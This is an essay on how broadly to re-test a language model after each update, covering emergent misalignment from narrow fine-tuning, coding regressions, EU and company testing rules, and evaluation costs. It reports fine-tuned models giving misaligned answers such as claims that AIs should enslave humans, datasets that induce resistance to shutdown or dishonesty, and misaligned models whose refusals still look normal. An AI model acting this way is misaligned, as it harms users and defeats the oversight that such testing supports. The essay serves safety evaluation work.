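# How broadly to re-test a language model after each update, and at what cost

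## Why a narrow update calls for a broad check

Regression testing a language model means checking, after a change to the model, that nothing that was acceptable before has become worse. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers rerun old tests after each edit. It is harder with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because a change made for one purpose can alter seemingly unrelated behaviour. Repeating every safety test after every change would address this problem, but the full set includes tests that need outside experts or long tasks with tools, and developers change their models far too often to run it each time. Most versions therefore get a cheaper check, and someone has to decide how broad it should be.

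Suppose a company's assistant passed all its tests in the spring. In June the company fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on a small specialised dataset, in this case five thousand good answers to questions about home insurance. The team will obviously test insurance answers. But fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the dataset doesn't cover, so the team has reason to check whether the model still declines to help with a nerve agent, writes working Python, and admits when it doesn't know something. Most people's instinct is to test close to the change, which is sound in conventional software but can miss these other changes in a language model.

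### The basic terms

A *checkpoint* is a saved version of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), taken during training or after an update. An *update* is any change that can alter the model's behaviour, including new weights, a new system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives the model), new tools and new serving software. The definition has to be this wide because changes outside the weights can also cause trouble. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for deciding which tests to rerun first, lists the underlying model, the prompts, the sampling settings, the surrounding program logic and the external tools as possible sources.

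A *regression* is a property that was acceptable before an update and is worse after it. To find regressions, testers do better to compare rates within categories than to rely on single answers or an overall average. One bad answer does not establish a regression, because a model's outputs are partly random and a better version can still fail an item that the old one passed. An average over the whole test suite hides which behaviour has changed, as Muse and colleagues point out. Suppose a suite has 50 categories of equal size, and acceptable answers in one of them fall from 95% to 70%. The overall average drops by only half a point, and if every other category gains a point, it rises.

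A *full re-evaluation* runs the complete set of capability, safeguard and alignment tests on the updated model, including expert tests and agentic ones, in which the model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. A *sweep* is a cheaper, mostly automated test of many kinds of behaviour, run to find regressions anywhere. Testers usually compare the updated model with the *reference model*, the last version that passed a full re-evaluation.

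*Coverage* is the share of the behaviours that matter in which a sweep would detect a regression of a given size. Coverage depends on that size, so the size has to be stated. If a team cares about 40 behaviours, and its sweep has enough prompts to detect a ten-point worsening in 30 of them, coverage is 75% for ten-point regressions. The same sweep might detect a one-point worsening in only two of the 40, so its coverage would be 5% for one-point regressions.

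### What programmers can skip, and why

Programmers have a good method for choosing which tests to skip after they edit conventional software, called regression test selection. It uses a map of which pieces of code depend on which others. If a test never runs the edited piece, directly or through other pieces, the edit cannot change the test's result, so they can skip it.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026), in *Names Are All You Need*, built such a tool for the programming language Python. It records every function, class and shared variable in a project, together with the names each one refers to. For a given test, it finds everything that matches a name in the test, then everything that matches a name in those results, and so on until it finds nothing new. It runs the test if this search reaches the edited code. On 500 real edits from ten projects, the tool skipped 69.9% of test files and cut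 total testing time by 45.6%. It selected every affected test for 498 of the edits (99.6%). Earlier work cited in the paper found that only about 8 to 17% of tests are relevant to a typical change, which makes the savings plausible.

A language model offers nothing comparable, because the same weights produce its answers about insurance and its answers about pathogens, and fine-tuning adjusts those weights. Some teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, but those matrices also take part in every answer. A dependency map would therefore show that every update can affect every test, so using it to select tests would be safe but would mean running all of them.

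If *s* is the score a model gives to a particular answer to a particular prompt, and Δ is the small change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, then to a first approximation the score changes by ∇*s* · Δ. This is the change in each weight times the score's sensitivity to that weight, summed over what may be billions of weights. For an unrelated prompt the sum might be close to zero, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't ensure this, because it uses only the answers in the dataset. A tester could calculate the sum for one prompt, but running the prompt is easier and gives the actual result. Either way, the tester must first think of the prompt.

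Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in robotics in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*. They study robots that perform a task by running several learned skills in sequence, and ask what to retest when someone retrains one skill. The retrained skill contains no edit that a program could read, and they call the change in behaviour "invisible to dependency graphs". Classical test selection guarantees that it omits no test that would have failed, but this guarantee doesn't hold for learned weights, so the error rate of any shortcut has to be measured. They tried the obvious shortcut of measuring how differently the candidate versions of a skill behaved. This failed to identify the version that mattered most, even though including that version changed the success rate on the whole task by up to 52 percentage points. The result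 comes from robot controllers and applies to language models only by analogy, but it is a reason to doubt that a small change needs only a small test.

Dependency analysis is still useful for the ordinary code around a model, but it stops working where that code calls the model.

### Evidence that behaviour shifts elsewhere

The lack of a guarantee matters because shifts outside the training domain happen in practice, and some are large.

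The best-known case comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o, acting as the *grader* (the model, rule or person that decides whether a response shows the behaviour being tested), scored each answer for harm, and a similar check removed incoherent answers. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original gave none. These answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and plainly illegal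 advice. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

Their control experiments give reason to doubt that an update can be judged by reading its data. Models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in each example had openly asked for it, say for teaching purposes. The same code therefore led to very different models depending on the request that came with it, but a reviewer who sorted datasets by topic would have labeled both insecure-code datasets the same way.

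Two further results suggest that a sweep should include more than refusal tests and chat-style prompts. The models tuned on insecure code still refused most explicitly harmful requests, so a team that ran only a standard refusal benchmark could have found no problem with a model that gave malicious answers to one in five ordinary questions. When the researchers asked for answers inside a Python template, a format closer to the training data, misalignment rose in all the models tuned on insecure code, including some that had shown none under plain questions and would have passed a sweep made up entirely of chat-style prompts.

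Fine-tuning on narrow data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. They gave each copy 168 prompts from outside the training domain and sampled eight responses per prompt, or 1,344 per copy. They counted a response as misaligned if their grader scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence. By this measure, 26.8% of the medical model's responses were misaligned, compared with 34.5% for the finance model and 27.3% for the sports model. A copy trained on good medical advice gave no misaligned responses in a pilot of 112, but the pilot used different prompts, so the comparison is loose.

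Those percentages depend as much on the prompts as on the models. Later in the same work, Haseeb and Tahir sampled the same three models on nine prompts from a set for which the medical model had already produced a misaligned answer. The rates were 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7%, 12 to 16 points higher.

The training data in all these experiments was bad in some way, but a company with five thousand sound insurance answers still faces some risk. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. In conversations unrelated to birds, the model then behaved as if it were the 19th century, citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Harmless customer data can also weaken a model's safeguards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), one of the newer benchmarks that split misalignment into separate behaviours,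 draws on 49 datasets across 19 domains, and the effect has been reported for 41 of the datasets.

Less dramatic losses matter too, and most teams will probably meet them first. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared the Python code that models wrote before and after an update, with ten attempts at each task. One update was a version of CodeLlama, an open coding model, fine-tuned on exercises in Kotlin, a different programming language. On HumanEval+, a benchmark of 164 short algorithm problems, slightly fewer programs failed their tests, but syntax errors rose by 12.93 percentage points, or about 21 more broken programs for each pass through the benchmark. A team that tracked only the main correctness score would have seen an improvement.

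The same pattern ran through other kinds of update. In the table the figures are changes in percentage points of tasks, except for speed.

| Update | Benchmark | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, fine-tuned on Kotlin | HumanEval+ | Incorrect programs, by 1.95 | Syntax errors, by 12.93 |
| CodeLlama, merged with Llama 2 | BigCodeBench | Incorrect programs, by 6.71 | Syntax errors, by 30.77 |
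| GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o | HumanEval+ | Incorrect programs, by 4.15 | Missing imports or declarations, by 10.73 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o | BigCodeBench | Duplicated code, by 1.13 | Missing imports or declarations, by 51.64; incorrect programs, by 12.19 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini | HumanEval+ | Incorrect programs, by 3.48 | Slower programs on 80.49% of tasks |

These models are old now, but the two rows for GPT-4o show that two respectable benchmarks can give opposite results for the same update. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that call on 139 software libraries, and the newer model's programs often lacked the line that loads a library. HumanEval+ tasks rarely need that line. A team that ran only HumanEval+ would have concluded that correctness went up and missed the drop on BigCodeBench.

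### The objection that the effect is fragile

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question whether the misalignment results should be taken at face value. They fine-tuned a larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Throughout, they tested it on the eight questions from the insecure-code experiment, collecting 50 responses to each. The first round of risky advice produced misalignment, as earlier work had found. But about 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment rate, and the second round of risky advice hardly raised it.

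The safe answers in the dataset turned out to be significantly longer than the risky ones, which explained the result. When the researchers made the lengths similar, a second round of risky advice did misalign the model again. They conclude that misalignment and repair both depend heavily on superficial features of the data, and that earlier demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment (EM) is. They add that this "does not imply that EM is absent".

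The misalignment appeared as expected, but the fix did not hold up. Controlling for length made the misalignment easier to bring back. The experiment used one model and mainly one dataset, so we can't tell from it how common the effect is. Rao and colleagues also ran StrongReject, a standard benchmark of harmful requests, and found no strong signal. This fits the earlier finding that a misaligned model's refusals can look normal.

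A second criticism concerns measurement. In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on human-like failures of AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same set of responses in several ways. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the grader and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. They also fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent answers were scored as misaligned. They treat this rate as a baseline that studies should subtract before attributing a special effect to harmful data. Measurements of ordinary coding ability can also depend on the grader. When Abbassi and colleagues replaced their unit tests with GPT-4o-mini as grader, the fine-tuned CodeLlama's score appeared to fall by about 3 points, whereas the tests showed a gain of about 2. The grader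 had caught only 40% of the faulty programs.

Testers should not plan a sweep assuming that a regression will show up at 20%, since that figure comes from one model, one dataset and eight selected questions. The reference model and the updated model need the same prompts, grader and thresholds, or the comparison may reflect a change in the test, such as a different grader, rather than a change in the model. A team that believes it has repaired a bad update should check whether the repair data differs in length or format from the data that caused the problem.

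I think this objection strengthens the case for a broad check. If the length of the answers can determine whether a shift lasts, a team can't assume that this month's dataset will do no harm just because last month's, on a similar subject, did none.

Whether the shift is a deep change of character or a surface habit matters much less to a company deciding on a release than to a theorist, because the user receives the same bad answer either way. Similarly, a researcher treats the aesthetic-preference result as a baseline to subtract, but to a tester it shows that a model can give one bad answer in seventeen after training on a harmless dataset.

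### Whether anyone can predict where to look

A narrow check would still be enough if someone could read the data and name the behaviours at risk. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. Their automated search found 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary training material but induce one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. In trials on a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers correctly identified an induced behaviour 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a frontier language model.

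The search optimised for surprise and used a very small model, so we can't infer from the count how often an ordinary dataset has such an effect. But Ye and colleagues cite a real case, in which a business-skills dataset used to train Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 turned out after deployment to increase dishonesty. Asking a strong model to read the data first is cheap and evidently worth doing, but the model is wrong about one time in seven, even on a question much easier than listing unprompted everything that might change.

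Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the effects of fine-tuning from the model's internal activations. Their method averages the activations that the training data produces in the untuned model, then adds that average back in while the model answers test questions. This took roughly a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. For data with a hidden bias towards pandas, the method predicted that the tuned model would name the panda as its favourite animal 25.8% of the time, and the actual rate rose from 13.4% to 30.0%. For data biased towards Ronald Reagan, it predicted 22.0%, but the actual rate was 98.4%. For New York City, it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the rate fell to 3.4%. Keyword searches and a language model reading the data detected nothing. Partial prediction is therefore possible, but only for behaviours that the tester already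 thinks to ask about. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) even defines side-effect misalignment as a change that only evaluation after tuning can reveal.

A team that doesn't know where an update has caused a regression can estimate how likely a narrow test is to miss it. Suppose the team can grade 500 responses and has divided the behaviours it cares about into 50 categories. It could grade 50 responses in each of the ten categories closest to the update, or ten in each of the 50. Now suppose the update has raised the rate of bad answers from zero to 27% in one category, roughly the rate in the medical experiment, and that this is equally likely to be any of the 50. The narrow test includes the affected category one time in five, so it finds the regression about 20% of the time. The broad test always includes ten responses from that category,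 and the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 96%. If the rate has risen to only 1%, both tests do badly, with about an 8% chance of finding the regression for the narrow test and 10% for the broad one. These figures assume independent responses and a grader that makes no mistakes. A team with good reason to expect trouble near the update should shift some of its testing there, but the evidence gives it little reason to shift all of it.

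A team that doesn't run a full re-evaluation has three cheaper options, which it can combine. It can sample prompts from every category of behaviour, which gives it some chance of catching a shift nobody predicted. It can keep a *probe set*, a fixed list of prompts or tasks that test properties known to break, and rerun it on every version. It can also give priority to *catastrophic-risk claims*, the statements on which a release decision depends, such as the claim that the model cannot give serious help with a biological weapon.

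## When a full re-evaluation is required and what it costs

After updating a model, most companies must decide for themselves whether a sweep is enough or the full set of tests is needed again. The rules that require a full assessment apply only to developers of the most capable models, and even they usually judge for themselves whether a change is large enough to require one. Smaller teams can still use these rules as a guide, since they are the most detailed public attempts to specify which updates need which tests.

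### The European rules

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers models that pose "systemic risk". The chapter assumes that about 5 to 15 companies will fall under it, and firms that modify another company's model come under different rules. Signatories must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful people.

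The Code has two levels of testing. Throughout a model's life, the developer runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, at trigger points it has chosen and justified in advance. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development or an expansion of user access. These tests are effectively sweeps, and they don't have to meet the Code's standards of rigour.

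The upper level is a full risk assessment, in which the developer identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards if they aren't. The developer must do this before first putting a model on the market, and again when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its written case for the model's safety "has been materially undermined". Further training, new tools and more computing time per answer can all undermine that case if they materially change the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) or its affordances (what its surroundings let it do). A serious incident or a new finding that the old tests were a poor guide to real use can also undermine it. If the developer deliberately makes a change that undermines the case, it must complete the full assessment before releasing the changed model.

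A full re-evaluation doesn't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. A developer that adds a browsing tool, for example, might need new cyberattack tests but could keep its biology results. The assessment also covers only systemic risks. The missing imports that Abbassi and colleagues found after a model upgrade would never trigger it, so a company that sells a coding assistant needs its own re-testing rule for such defects.

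The arrangement is also somewhat circular, because a full assessment is required when the developer has grounds to think something material has changed, and after an ordinary fine-tune those grounds will mostly come from the lighter tests. A regression that the lighter tests miss therefore won't trigger the full assessment that might have found it. For example, a light check consisting of a refusal benchmark would have given the developer of Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model no reason to run a full assessment.

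Even without these triggers, a developer has to update the Model Report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. The developer sends the report, which sets out the safety case and the test results, to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if a more capable model is less than a month from release, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the developer has identified.

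### The "similarly safe or safer" test

This last exception matters most to anyone who releases many updates, because it sets formal conditions for when one model's results can cover another. The comparison starts from a "safe reference model". Normally this is a model that has completed the full assessment, whose risks the developer judged acceptable and whose report the AI Office has received. A model already on the market when the Code appeared can also qualify, even if it never went through that process. In either case, the developer must know the model well and have no other reason to doubt its safety.

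A new model is similarly safe or safer, with regard to a given risk, if it meets three conditions.

1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the risk could come about.
2. On light, up-to-date benchmarks of general capability and of capability relevant to the risk, all its scores are equal to or below the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
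3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen.

A model that passes does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk, which removes one of the slower parts of a full assessment.

The benchmarks in the second condition measure only a model's capabilities. Its tendencies fall under the third condition, which counts only *known* differences. If a developer fine-tunes its reference model and the exam scores stay the same, the new model passes the second condition even if the rate of misaligned answers to everyday questions rises from zero to 20%. It fails the third only if someone ran a test that revealed the change. A smaller problem is that, with enough benchmarks, even an identical model will score higher on some of them by chance.

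The test is better at preventing slow drift. If ten monthly updates each raise a biology score by one point, each new version looks harmless next to its predecessor, but the tenth is ten points above the reference model. The Code requires comparison with the reference model, because a model does not become a reference merely by being similar to one. Any team can make the same comparison at almost no cost by keeping the reference model's results on file.

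However, if new evidence shows that a fixed reference model was less safe than everyone thought, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the skipped assessment for each model that relied on it. A company with eight fine-tunes that relied on one reference could then have to do eight assessments.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels of testing. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that would suggest the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. "Deep dives" are slower and check whether the automated tests can be trusted. They include red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful results out of the model, and laboratory studies. OpenAI says it made this split because it releases models more often than it used to and needs tests that can keep up.

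Every model the framework covers goes through the scalable evaluations. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which decides whether to order a deep dive. So in principle, even a new frontier model could pass the capability check on automated tests alone.

Updates fall under the framework if they have a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Examples include a decision to let customers fine-tune a model and an incremental update with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A developer can hardly know about an unexpected increase before testing for it, so this trigger also depends on some lighter check. A footnote covers models that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils (trains to imitate a larger one) or quantises (stores at lower numerical precision). If the parent model was below the "High" threshold,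 these ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This is a reasonable rule about capability, because storing weights less precisely is unlikely to make a model better at virology. But most of the evidence for unexpected effects of fine-tuning concerns behaviour, which the footnote doesn't cover.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets European and Californian rules. It follows the EU Code closely, with a few differences in wording. Under the Code, a developer can skip the six-month update if capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed". OpenAI will skip it if capabilities "have not materially changed". If an update made a model more willing to deceive its users but no more capable, the Code's wording would require a new report and OpenAI's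 arguably would not. The Code also commits signatories to running lighter tests continuously, whereas OpenAI "may from time to time" run them, for example when it releases an updated model. The framework does keep the Code's general rule that OpenAI will reassess a model if something has materially undermined its safety case. It is a public summary of a longer document, which may be stricter.

Anthropic has separated its main risk analysis from its releases. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly deployed on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those it has already analysed, or if a model in internal use could pose significantly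 greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on 2 December.

A schedule like this can leave a long gap between a model's release and the first Risk Report that covers it. Suppose a report published on 31 July covers the models in deployment on 1 July, and the company releases an update on 2 July. If the update is no more capable than its predecessor, no separate analysis is due. The next report may come as late as 31 January, almost seven months after the release, and if the company withdraws the model in December, neither report has to cover it. Anthropic publishes a system card, which describes the model and its test results, with new model releases, so the model would still be tested, but the fuller argument about risk would come late or not at all.

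Anthropic's earlier rules were more mechanical. The first version of its policy required evaluations at least every three months. According to Anthropic's own history of the policy, it once finished a round three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. It then lengthened the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Until February 2026, the policy also required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). This threshold left little room for dispute, but it was a poor guide to small updates. For example, the insecure-code fine-tune of GPT-4o would have added almost nothing to the model's training compute.

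California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, takes a third approach. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The largest developers must also explain in their published frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. The law requires disclosure but lets the company choose which tests to run. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the law's basic design is that companies devise their own risk practices and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar legal frameworks.

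The differences are easier to see when the three sets of rules meet the same updates.

| Update | EU Code | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy of a model below the danger thresholds | Lighter tests, unless something material has changed | Ordinarily no additional safety measures | Next Risk Report |
| Same weights, new tools for browsing and running code | Full assessment before release, if the change undermines the safety case | Scalable evaluations, if the old reports no longer fit | Next Risk Report, unless significantly more capable |
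| More training, clear gain in capability | Full assessment before release, if the change undermines the safety case | Scalable evaluations, if a new threshold is plausibly within reach | Separate analysis, if significantly more capable |
| More training, same capability, worse behaviour | Full assessment before release, if the change undermines the safety case | Only the general rule on undermined safety cases | Separate analysis if in internal use and significantly riskier, otherwise next Risk Report |
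| No change for six months | No new report | No new report | New Risk Report anyway |

The fourth row is the most worrying in light of the fine-tuning experiments, and the company policies are least helpful there.

### Who decides what is "material"

Almost every entry in that table depends on an adverb such as "materially" or "significantly", which the company that made the update interprets first. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases about coverage, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations on safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and then inform the board. Under the Code, the developer makes the judgement and the AI Office reads the result.

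There is a decent case for leaving it this way. Anthropic's three-month deadline, for example, was a fixed rule that encouraged worse testing, and its compute trigger did not cover the updates that most teams make. In February 2026, the company rewrote its policy and dropped several firm commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite defended the move away from "hard commitments" and pointed out that the company had always been able to revise them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a promise that a company won't keep.

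GovAI also worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and he called flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle. Most of this dispute was about whether a company should bind itself to stop development, but the same reasoning applies to a promise to re-test.

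Careful evaluators can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic and METR, an independent evaluation group, recently did. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Its August 2026 Risk Report covered the models it had in July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on access to extensive non-public data, agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In February, Anthropic had conceded that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold took judgements "more subjective than we would like".

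Developers' discretion over which tests to run is easier to defend than their discretion over whether to test at all. Choosing a good biology test takes expertise that developers have and legislators mostly lack. Deciding that a change is immaterial takes much less expertise, and that decision saves the developer weeks of delay and a good deal of money.

Writing the limits down before training begins would partly solve this. The Code already requires something similar. Developers must list in each Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which the safety case would no longer hold, and if one of them occurs, that is a ground for reassessment. A developer could write that its safety case fails if the model gains the ability to run code, scores more than five points above the reference model on a biology benchmark, or gives misaligned answers to more than 1% of ordinary questions. People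 could still argue about the numbers, but they would do so before anyone knew whether the update exceeded them.

Another option is to assume that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI has treated some models as above a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, because it did not want to rely solely on its subjective judgements. Either practice saves the expense of proving that a model is not dangerous. The developer instead spends the money on safeguards and on showing that they work, so this approach suits a developer that would need those safeguards soon anyway.

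### When an earlier checkpoint's results can stand

A full re-evaluation takes weeks, and training rarely stops in the meantime. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If a team produces a new candidate every week, it will have four newer ones by the time the results come in. The team can release the version it tested, or release a newer one and argue that the old results still apply.

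All three sets of rules permit some version of that argument. The Code lets a developer keep the parts of an assessment that are still appropriate. OpenAI may pick a suitable checkpoint to test during development if it expects a severe risk to arise before release. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and to justify each grouping. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August shows how this can look in practice. Its contents pages list about 60 pages of misalignment analysis, centred on Mythos 5 and a model called only "Model 2", and about one page on all other models.

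Whether such an argument holds depends on the kind of result. Findings that a model *cannot* do something carry over fairly well, provided the tested version was at least as capable as the released one. This is why OpenAI runs its capability tests on a version that rarely refuses, with the highest settings and the best available supporting software. If that version cannot guide a novice through making a pathogen, a later one that differs only in its refusal training probably can't either, so one expensive test can support a series of releases.

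Findings about what a model *will* do carry over poorly from one update to the next. Late training is meant to adjust refusals, honesty and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), and it can also change them by accident. A refusal rate measured three checkpoints ago may no longer hold for the current model.

Suppose a developer ran its full set of tests on checkpoint 3 and wants to release checkpoint 7. It can still rely on its earlier study of whether the model helps novices with biology if the automated biology scores have not risen and the model has no new tools. It should rerun the jailbreak tests and the agentic tests of whether the model oversteps its instructions, because four rounds of training could have changed either result. If checkpoint 7 can browse the web and checkpoint 3 could not, the biology study is also in doubt, since a model that couldn't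 recall a protocol might now look it up.

Capability results also go out of date when the weights stay the same. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better prompts and tools keep appearing. A team that reuses a result from last year assumes that nobody has since found a better way to use the model.

### What the full set costs

The best-known public cost figure for agentic testing comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton University. In 2025 it spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or about $1.84 per run, across nine models and nine benchmarks in areas such as coding, web browsing and customer service. A developer with 1,000 agentic tasks might run each one five times on the version it plans to release and five times on a version that doesn't refuse. Those 10,000 runs would cost about $18,400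 at the same price.

Safety tests at the frontier can cost far more per run because the tasks are longer. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, describes security benchmarks that are becoming too expensive to build and run as they use more compute. The test material can be expensive too. The head of one testing company told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on unpublished software flaws, known as zero-days. He would have to buy them on the exploit market, where each can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

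Staff are the next large cost. The Code calls for evaluation teams with both technical skill and knowledge of the particular risk, for which it suggests a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. It also calls for engineers to check the results for software bugs and stray refusals, which can make a model look less capable than it is.

A rough budget shows how these costs compare. The price per run comes from the leaderboard, and the price of a zero-day is the middle of the range Axios reported. The other rates and all the quantities are assumptions.

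| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic runs | 10,000 at $1.84 | $18,400 |
| Evaluation staff | 6 people for 20 days at $1,000 a day | $120,000 |
| Outside expert red-teamers | 10 people for 5 days at $1,500 a day | $75,000 |
| **Each re-evaluation** | | **$213,400** |
| Zero-day tasks, bought once | 5 at $75,000 | $375,000 |

On these figures, compute is less than a tenth of the recurring cost, and it would exceed the cost of labor only if each run cost more than $19.50. If the runs were long tasks at $100 each, compute alone would cost $1 million. For comparison, a sweep of 500 short answers at ten cents each, including grading, costs $50.

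The separate line for zero-days matters when a team plans for many updates, because building a test is a one-time cost. The team can then run the test on every later version until the flaw becomes public or the task leaks into training data. The first full evaluation is therefore the most expensive, and a team that knows it will make frequent updates often has good reason to spend more on tests that can be rerun automatically.

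The budget leaves out human studies. In an uplift study, researchers give one group access to the model and another group only ordinary resources, then compare their performance on a task related to the risk. Some studies put participants in a real laboratory, and these come closest to measuring the feared harm. But researchers have to recruit volunteers, supervise them and wait for them to finish, and extra computers don't speed this up. A developer is unlikely to repeat such a study for each update, so the rules for carrying over old results matter most for human studies.

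Expert red-teaming may be getting cheaper. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or exceed the combined findings of its hundreds of bug bounty participants, whom it pays for successful attacks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal in October 2026. The company compared an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September on the filters that block help with biological weapons. If other developers can do the same, part of today's full re-evaluation could move into the sweep and run on every version. However, the result covers only getting past a filter. Judging whether the output would help someone build a weapon still takes a subject expert, or a grader that such an expert has checked.

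### Calendar time and outside testers

Money is often less of an obstacle than time. If every update needed 20 business days of testing, a company with monthly updates would be testing almost constantly. Users would also wait a month for each improvement, including safety fixes. A developer may sometimes accept such delays. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up. But a company is unlikely to accept such delays for every minor update.

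Outside testers get the least time. Some told Axios that they now have days to examine a model, down from weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and it limits how many requests they can send. If each of the 10,000 runs in the budget needs 100 requests and the connection allows 60 requests a minute, the tests would take about eleven and a half days without a break. A tester with five days would complete 43% of them, or only about 11% if four groups shared the connection equally. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that outsiders tested a model unless it also gives the number of days and runs.

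Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says these problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". The Code would give outside evaluators adequate time and access, but it exempts similarly safe models, so evaluators would never see many updates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation on testing and auditing, along with evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic, which he heads, has begun working with such evaluators. Evaluators already inside the company could start testing a new checkpoint the day it exists, which would save some of the weeks now spent arranging access.

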